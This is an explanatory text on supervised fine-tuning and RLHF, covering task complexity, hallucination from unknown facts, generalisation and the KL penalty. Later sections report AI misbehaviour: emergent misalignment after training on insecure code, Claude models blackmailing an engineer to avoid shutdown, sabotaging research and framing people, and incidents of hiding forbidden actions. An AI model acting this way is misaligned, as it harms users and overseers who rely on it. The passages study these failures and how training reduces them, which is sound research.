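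Fine-tuning can add facts too. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama 3's pretraining data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). After training on these questions and answers, the base model got 65 of the 100 right. It got 37 right when the questions required a second step, such as naming that artist's father. A copy first trained on multi-step questions about older facts got 81 right on the original questions and 55 on the two-step ones. The scores on the original questions mostly measure memorisation, because the model was trained on those same questions, but the two-step scores show that it could use some of the new facts.

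This evidence doesn't settle whether the mathematics demonstrations taught Llama 3 new reasoning or made it use existing reasoning more reliably, because the scores would look the same in either case.

### Measuring how much information adaptation needs

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. They ask for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights:

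C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the score to reach, θ the weights and P a program. The program can contain a prompt, demonstrations for fine-tuning the model, or additional weights. In this version, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit. They used the model to compress any text in the program. A token with probability p under the model takes up about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model was already likely to generate takes up almost no space.

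With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems. Without such help, none of the base models tested had solved more than 29.6%. A program of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Much of an apparent gain in mathematical ability can therefore come from a prompt a few sentences long, so rising GSM8K scores don't prove that a model has learned new reasoning.

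The later gains required much longer programs. Raising the large Olmo 3 model's GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of only 58.4%. This agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that training can achieve more than a few examples do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this finding is consistent with their version of the hypothesis, which allows the necessary program length to grow with the target score.

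Defining superficial adaptation by program length makes the claim clearer but also easier to satisfy. The definition does not specify how short the program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Length also measures the amount of information, not its kind. A kilobyte has room for perhaps a dozen new facts, so a short program could add knowledge, while an elaborate format could require a long one.

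By the same measure, post-training reduced how much information users had to supply to get the best performance from SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. After full post-training, which included SFT, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the models' scores on mathematics and instruction following. However, the developers had included training data for both tests, which could explain part of the effect.

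### What changes inside the network

Another approach is to compare a model's internals before and after SFT. A language model is a stack of layers, and for every token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

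They used a similarity measure that equals 1 when both models arrange a set of inputs in the same way relative to one another. For the largest model, the measure stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last one. The attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, also changed most in the top layers. This roughly fits the hypothesis, since the last layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of the next token.

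The layers that change most in ordinary SFT are not necessarily where the most useful changes happen. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune selected layers of OLMo 2 7B. Training only the middle layers gave a GSM8K score of 37.5%, against 28% for training all layers. Training only the top fifth or the bottom fifth did worse.

High overall similarity can also hide specific changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and the use of software tools. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. After training on logical inference, the similarity between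 these features in a late layer was only 0.557.

Every kind of training affected some features that had no apparent connection to the task. But Chopra's starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study shows the effect of further SFT, not the effect of a first round on a base model. The autoencoder had also learned its features from the model before the extra training, so it may represent the new activations poorly, which would exaggerate the difference. If SFT does disturb unrelated features, it could damage knowledge that the demonstrations don't cover.

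### Facts the model does not know

Suppose a specialist's demonstration gives the year an obscure hospital opened. If the model learned the year in pretraining, it learns to state something it knows. If it didn't, SFT still raises the probability of that year, and the model may learn more generally to give a precise, plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped develop PPO and InstructGPT, made this argument in a 2023 talk. It also applies in reverse. If a demonstrator writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold answers it could give. The right response depends on what is in the model's weights, which the demonstrator cannot see.

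Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a possible solution, because it scores the model's own attempts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Training with this reward would favour answering when the model is fairly likely to be right and saying "I don't know" otherwise, and nobody would have to find out in advance which questions it can answer.

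In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more, meaning produce more false or invented statements. They used a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten sets of worked examples and sampled 16 further answers with each set. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

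The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference to the test score. The damage came with longer training. After 50 epochs, the model had memorised everything, and its score was lower the more unknown facts the data had contained. A simple formula described the results well:

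test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning an unknown fact reduced performance slightly more than learning a known one improved it.

In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on facts it did not know. On test questions that the original model had answered correctly every time, accuracy was 95.6% when they stopped training early and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge did not support.

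These results also count against the strict form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Every dataset taught the same simple format, but the choice of facts affected the score. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time gave the best score, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right. This suggests that demonstrations can help a model use knowledge that it recalls inconsistently.

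### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

A model that gives wrong answers after learning new facts may have acquired a bad habit, or it may have lost some of the old facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They first reproduced the basic result with Qwen2.5 1.5B. As the model learned new facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. It did not fall this way when the training data contained no unknown facts.

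They then made up places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, training on the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but training on the codes never lowered it by more than 4. If SFT simply taught a habit of asserting things without knowing them, both sets should have done similar harm, because the model knew nothing about either.

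Partly random names gave intermediate results. With 10,000 facts for each kind of name, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the two partly random kinds, and 10.3 points for fully name-like names. Accuracy fell more for the kinds of name whose activations in the base model were closer to those for real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory that stores links between subjects and answers. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer about an old subject by

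learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two subjects

If the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece. The representation of a random code overlaps with that of hardly any real city, so teaching the model about the code doesn't change what it already knows.

This is good evidence that much of the damage is forgetting. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing, since a model might learn to guess only about things that resemble its training examples, and random codes do not resemble names like Milan. More importantly, the experiment tested questions that the model could originally answer, while Schulman was mainly concerned with questions that it cannot answer, where the best response is to admit that it doesn't know. A model that never sees "I don't know" as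 an acceptable answer may learn to guess at those questions even if it forgets nothing.

### Ways to reduce the damage

The simplest remedies are to stop training before the model memorises the unknown facts, or to leave those facts out of the training data. Stopping early can conflict with other aims, since InstructGPT's SFT models and those of Kopiczko and colleagues improved over many epochs. Leaving out unknown facts requires testing the model on each one, which is feasible for short answers but hard for a page of medical advice with dozens of claims.

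Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a dataset where half of the facts were unknown. With early stopping, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling therefore reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% of all test questions, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. After 50 epochs, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, while the original model's had dropped to 38.8%.

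This is an improvement if a wrong answer is sufficiently worse than no answer, as it usually would be in medicine. But the labels are right only for the model the researchers tested, because a stronger model would get some of the facts marked as unknown right. So a developer cannot ask contractors to write "I don't know" demonstrations once and reuse them for every later model.

Kaplan and colleagues offer two remedies that leave the demonstrations unchanged. One is to train only the attention parts of the network and freeze the rest. The model then learned the question-and-answer format and forgot little, with 93% accuracy on old facts. But it learned only 1% of the new facts, so this remedy suits a developer who wants to teach only the format.

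The other is a form of self-distillation. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then added a term to the SFT loss that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Forgetting of old facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. The method also reduced forgetting from 7.4 points to 1.7 in training on 15,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations, with no decline in the rated quality of responses.

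A developer can also put the necessary facts in the prompt, as WebGPT did with the passages it had collected. When Raghavendra and colleagues included the relevant news event with each question, their practised model scored 86 on the direct questions and 71 on the two-step ones, compared with 81 and 55 after training on the events.

### Invented facts in InstructGPT

InstructGPT offers a rough check on the idea that imitation causes models to invent information and reinforcement learning reduces this. For customer requests, such as summaries, that should be answered only from a supplied text, OpenAI's contractors recorded whether the response contained information that was not in the text. In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI reported rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT models and 17.2% for InstructGPT, combining models of different sizes. Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT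 in their paper. On these tasks, SFT greatly reduced invention, but the models that also went through reinforcement learning invented information more than twice as often as the SFT models.

These tasks are not a fair test of Schulman's argument, although the result is the opposite of what a simple reading of it would predict. The contractor and the model were both given the text, so a good demonstration contained no facts that the model lacked. It showed the model how to keep to the text, which imitation can teach well. Reinforcement learning may have weakened this behaviour if the reward model gave higher scores to fuller answers and did not detect invented details, but OpenAI's figures do not show the cause.

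The results were different for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Here the model had no text to consult. In the same announcement, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 22.4% for GPT-3, 20.6% for the SFT models and 41.3% for InstructGPT. SFT did not help but reinforcement learning did, as Schulman's argument would suggest. His argument assumes a reward that penalises false statements, but InstructGPT's reward model was trained only on contractors' preferences. Such a reward can discourage myths that contractors know are false without discouraging invented details in summaries that they did not check closely.

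## How far demonstrated behaviour spreads to other situations

Demonstrations cover only a small part of what users will ask, so developers rely on the model to generalise, or apply what it has learned to requests unlike those in its training set. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. Generalisation can also go wrong. Copies of Llama 2 fine-tuned only on translation into English often repeated an English sentence when asked to translate it into another language.

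### New types of task

Google's FLAN was an early test of whether fine-tuning a model on some types of task makes it better at others. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 research datasets into 12 task types, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

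To test a type of task, "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model only on other types, leaving out closely related ones. For example, before testing natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), it also removed the paraphrase datasets.

FLAN did better than its own base model on most datasets. It also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt and FLAN used the best-performing template for each dataset. On 10 of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given worked examples. The gains came on tasks that people would naturally phrase as instructions, such as inference, question answering and translation. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which asked the model to finish a sentence or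 paragraph. A base model already does this, so an instruction adds little. The behaviour that carried over was mainly following instructions, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well.

Wei and colleagues found that average scores on three held-out types of task rose as they added more types to the training set, up to the maximum of seven, although sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Model size mattered even more, as fine-tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made it worse for those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the training tasks.

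The instructions themselves were necessary too. A model trained on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", did much worse on held-out tasks, and so did a model trained with the name of the dataset in front of each input. The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained without instructions, because it first saw them in the test, but the model trained with dataset names also did badly when the test used names.

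FLAN's held-out tasks were still research tasks, unlike most of what OpenAI's customers wanted. This helps explain why GPT-3 did slightly worse on customers' prompts when fine-tuned on FLAN or T0 than when fine-tuned on contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues report that the FLAN and T0 models were only about as good as the original GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. They conclude that the two datasets were not diverse enough for these customers.

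Some of InstructGPT's mistakes show the same dependence on what the data covered. The model sometimes accepted a question's false premise, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few such questions. Expressions of doubt, in contrast, spread too far. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility, and the model sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question with one clear answer. These observations are of the finished model, after reinforcement learning, so the excessive doubt probably came more from the reward model than from the demonstrations.

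### New rules for a familiar task

A model can also fail when the task stays the same and one rule changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model receives four cards and has to write a calculation with their numbers that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt said so. For example, adding a jack, a queen and two twos gives 24 under the training rule but 27 under the test rule.

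In the navigation task, the model followed directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with turns such as "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers began with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts images, and gave it an initial round of SFT. From that point they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing. These are the scores under the changed rules, measured as the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps:

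| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Every score fell with more SFT and rose with reinforcement learning. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be ordinary forgetting. The model probably kept answering with compass directions, which are never valid under the new rule.

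Changes in the images had similar effects. Before further training, the model solved 23.6% of games with red cards. Training on black cards lowered this to 13.7% in the copy given more SFT and raised it to 41.2% in the copy given reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues found that the extra SFT had made the model worse at reading the cards. They suspect that it fitted the many reasoning tokens in each demonstration at the expense of the few that name the cards. The SFT loss would allow this, since it gives the tokens that name cards no more weight than any others.

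Reinforcement learning still needed the initial SFT. When the researchers applied it to the base model without SFT, every run failed. The base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program could not extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. SFT gave the responses a stable format. But a copy that had been fine-tuned too heavily kept applying the old rule, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rules.

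### How general the result is

The paper's title claims more than its experiments support. In the card game, the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed about 85% of the time under the new rule. It could also submit several answers to each problem and received feedback from the checker after each one. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round. Much of the trained model's advantage over the starting model therefore depended on the feedback, though the evidence that extra SFT did damage is harder to dismiss.

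The demonstrations were also unusually narrow. They all used the same rule, so "a king is 10" fitted the data as well as "read the rule and apply it". Demonstrations that used several rules would have made the first reading fail during training. Narrowness cannot be the whole explanation, since reinforcement learning also used a single rule and did not have the same effect. One difference is that reinforcement learning uses responses the model wrote itself, many of which may already have taken the stated rule into account, while SFT trains the model to reproduce fixed text it did not write.

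*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also studies models that process images. It accepts that SFT tends to generalise less well than reinforcement learning, but looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering that data to narrow the gap. It also notes that for fairly small models, SFT on a stronger model's responses can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning.

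Another approach changes the loss. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, show that SFT can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning. Let y* be the demonstrated response to prompt x, and π(y | x) the policy's probability for a response y. The average SFT update is then

E [ (1{y = y*} / π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

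E is the average over responses sampled from the policy, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The term 1{y = y*} is 1 if the sampled response exactly matches the demonstrated one and 0 otherwise. The policy produces the demonstrated response with probability π(y* | x), which cancels the division by that same probability and leaves the ordinary SFT update.

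In this form, the fraction acts as a reward. It is zero for a correct answer worded differently from the demonstration, and it is largest when the policy gives the demonstrated response the lowest probability. An unlikely demonstration can therefore change the model a great deal, whether it contains a useful idea or just an odd choice of words.

Jiang and colleagues describe a method called DFT that counteracts this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, p. Ordinary SFT pushes up the score of a demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, so DFT does so in proportion to p(1 − p). The push falls from 0.95 to about 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.05, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for one with a probability of 0.5. The model then learns mostly from text that was already fairly likely under it, which should disturb less of its existing knowledge but will probably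 slow its learning of anything new. In the cheese example, the end-of-turn token started at a probability of 0.05, so DFT would at first have taught the model very little about stopping.

### Insecure code and general misbehaviour

A model also learns conduct from its demonstrations, such as whether to be honest or to refuse a harmful request, and this conduct can spread to surprisingly different situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained as an assistant, on 6,000 demonstrations. In each one, the assistant answered a programming request with code that had a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. The data contained nothing about ethics or AI.

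The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. "Emergent misalignment" is the name for this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others.

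Models trained to give unsuspecting users insecure code became hostile, but models trained on the same code did not when the users in the dataset said they needed insecure examples for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore cannot have caused the hostility. The two datasets differed in what the responses implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly gives a trusting user dangerous code is probably malicious, while someone who provides the same code for a lesson is being helpful. The persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues offers a similar explanation, that training makes a model more likely to act as the kind of character who would have written the demonstrations.

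Most of the answers were still normal, even on questions chosen because they brought out the problem. But a developer who tested the model only on programming would have missed the change.

### Advice to people and the model's own conduct

Good conduct can spread in the same way, although a large dataset about the right subject may not be enough. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they worked as agents, using software tools to carry out a task on their own. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this bad behaviour largely to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had used ordinary chat without tools, which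 had been enough for chat assistants but did not carry over reliably to agents.

Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens) in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. This only reduced the rate to 15%.

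Next, they generated the responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant made the same decision as before, but its responses discussed the ethical reasons for it more often. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%, and a version with 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

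In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model applied what it had learned from advising users to its own decisions, in a setting with tools that the advice conversations never included.

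The content of the responses mattered as well as the subject of the conversations. Claude wrote a first response to each user, then revised it to follow the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Both kinds of dataset therefore had a large effect only when the responses explained the reasons well.

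The models differed more on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure, while training on scenarios like the original tests did not reduce misbehaviour on these separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

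Anthropic designed the data, tests and audits itself, and ran the experiments mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. A model might behave well in these tests but badly in situations that nobody thought to include.

A later assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey's team investigates such incidents, and the assessment covers reinforcement learning as well as SFT. It doesn't contradict the success of the advice dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues found after trying many others that worked less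 well.

There is also evidence that the effects of targeted training can sometimes spread. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also improved behaviour on a held-out benchmark and in audits with longer conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents practised on. However, this is weak evidence about what demonstrations alone can do, because the agents could choose the training method as well as the data and aimed to improve several benchmarks at once.

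### Which features of the data matter

Variety in the demonstrations seems to matter because a model can do well in training by learning something that works only for one rule, language or setting if every example shares it. This is probably why FLAN improved with more types of task. Variety also makes bad conduct spread further. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on 500 different examples of insecure code became less hostile than models trained on 6,000, even with the same number of training steps.

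Even superficial variety in training prompts can help behaviour spread to other situations. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat requests, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The model's behaviour in the agent tests then improved somewhat faster, presumably because it no longer associated good conduct only with plain chat.

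Explanations probably help for a related reason. The response "I won't alter these records" fits many rules, including one that covers only that type of record. Adding an explanation of why secretly altering records is wrong leaves fewer possible rules, and the same explanation applies to blackmail. This is an interpretation of the results. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and the responses with better explanations may also have been better written in other ways.

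How far demonstrated behaviour spreads also depends on whether the model connects the new situation with the character in its demonstrations. When the researchers changed the AI's name from Claude to something else in one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where fictional AIs often behave badly.

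For this problem, they trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This text resembled pretraining data rather than demonstrations. They then ran a short round of ordinary SFT on chats. With a large collection of such text, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Documents also taught the model the contents of the constitution better than chats with the same information did. The researchers suggest, much as Schulman argued, that chats stating unfamiliar facts may also teach the model that the assistant makes things up about that subject.

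## How reinforcement learning uses the fine-tuned model

In RLHF, reward modeling and reinforcement learning both start from the SFT model and depend on what it can already do. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Reddit summaries, then used it to generate summaries for contractors to compare and to initialize the reward model's weights. They then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of it as the reference for the KL penalty.

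### Comparisons and the reward model

For the comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries of each Reddit post from several sources, including the SFT model, the person who wrote the post and, in later rounds, the latest policy.

These samples should resemble what the policy will write during reinforcement learning, because a reward model can give misleading scores to unfamiliar text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested this in an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In one version, contractors compared only responses from the starting model. In the other, they kept comparing new responses as the policy changed, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model. The two versions did equally well at continuing passages from books in a cheerful or descriptive style. On summaries, contractors preferred the version with up-to-date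 comparisons, and the other version's summaries often contained inaccurate statements.

To make a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the SFT model and added a layer that turns its activations into a single score. If two responses to a prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Training raises the probability of the choices that contractors made. This probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT with the contractors' demonstrations. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration.

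The reward model does not have to start from the SFT model. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started InstructGPT's reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public datasets. Starting from plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model gave similar results.

PPO also needs a value function, a network that predicts the final score while the response is still incomplete. Stiennon and colleagues initialized it with the weights of the reward model, which had itself started from the SFT model. They kept its weights separate from the policy's so that its early updates could not damage what the policy had learned.

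### The KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward for giving response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, π_SFT is the frozen SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT model to give a response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.2 the deduction is 0.46 points. If the policy is less likely than the SFT model to give a response, the same term adds to the reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the policy and the SFT model, which is never negative.

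The KL penalty averages over the policy's responses, whereas SFT averages over the demonstrators' responses. SFT therefore makes the model imitate even careless demonstrations, but the policy can drop careless answers with only a small penalty. If the policy gives up half of the SFT model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the penalty is only log 2, or 0.69, before multiplying by β. The penalty is far larger if the policy adopts a response that the SFT model would almost never give.

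Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep trying different responses instead of settling on one, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because contractors judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive.

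Policies trained with the same β sometimes ended up at very different distances from the reference model, which made runs hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β automatically by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy had moved too far. The target was 6 for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. A policy would be at a distance of about 6 if it always gave one particular response to which the reference model assigned a probability of 1 in 400.

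### The best policy under the penalty

The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty has a simple formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write it as

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, substitute it into the average reward for a prompt, which becomes

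β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy can do better.

Under this formula, the result depends heavily on how often the SFT model already gives good answers. Suppose β is 0.2, a good answer earns 1 point and a bad one earns 0. The best policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of a good answer by exp(1/0.2), or about 148. If the SFT model gives a good answer 1% of the time, the odds go from 1:99 to 148:99, and the probability rises to 60%. If it gives a good answer one time in a million, the probability rises only to about 0.015%.

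In the first case, the policy stops at 60% because going further would raise the penalty more than the score. At 60%, the average score is 0.60 and the average penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. A policy that always gave the good answer would score 1 but have a penalty of 0.92, which leaves 0.08.

Direct preference optimisation, the method used for Olmo 3 between SFT and reinforcement learning, relies on the same formula. Rearranging it gives the score of a response in terms of the two policies:

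r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the method compares two of those responses. The method therefore needs no separate reward model. The SFT model still supplies the starting weights and typically serves as the reference model.

In practice, training may stop well short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a simple test in which an automatic classifier rewarded positive text. After two million responses, their policies were still clearly below it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

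### InstructGPT's settings

For InstructGPT, OpenAI set β to 0.02, a tenth of the value in the example. At the optimum, a lead of 0.1 points then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 148, although the reward model predicts that people would prefer it only 52.5% of the time. A policy that reached this optimum would strongly favour responses that people only slightly preferred, and it would magnify small errors in the reward model.

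The amount of training also limited how far the policy could move. The policy wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, roughly eight per prompt. A response with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly never appear, so its score could not directly affect training. The policy could still learn something relevant from other prompts, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt.

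OpenAI used human ratings to compare several values of β. Ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or with β at 2. OpenAI found this even though it was also mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

OpenAI started reinforcement learning from an SFT model trained for two epochs on a mix that included 10% pretraining text. The SFT model that contractors rated was a different one, trained for 16 epochs. For the two-epoch model, OpenAI chose a learning rate that gave a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text.

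OpenAI also tried one epoch instead of two, and 0% or 50% pretraining text instead of 10%. Only the 10% mix stood out, and overall the reinforcement learning results did not seem sensitive to these choices. But all of these variants were trained on the demonstrations for at least one epoch, so the comparison does not show what would have happened without SFT. It also provides little evidence about very long SFT, which can leave a policy with too little variety in its responses.

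### When no attempt succeeds

InstructGPT's reward model gave every response a score, so the policy could learn even from two poor responses if one was slightly better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K, the same formula as for rejection sampling.

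If the policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. In a batch of 1,000 problems at that rate, only about 16 would give the model anything to learn from. An SFT stage that raised the success rate to 10% would raise the chance of at least one success to 81%, making about 50 times as many problems useful.

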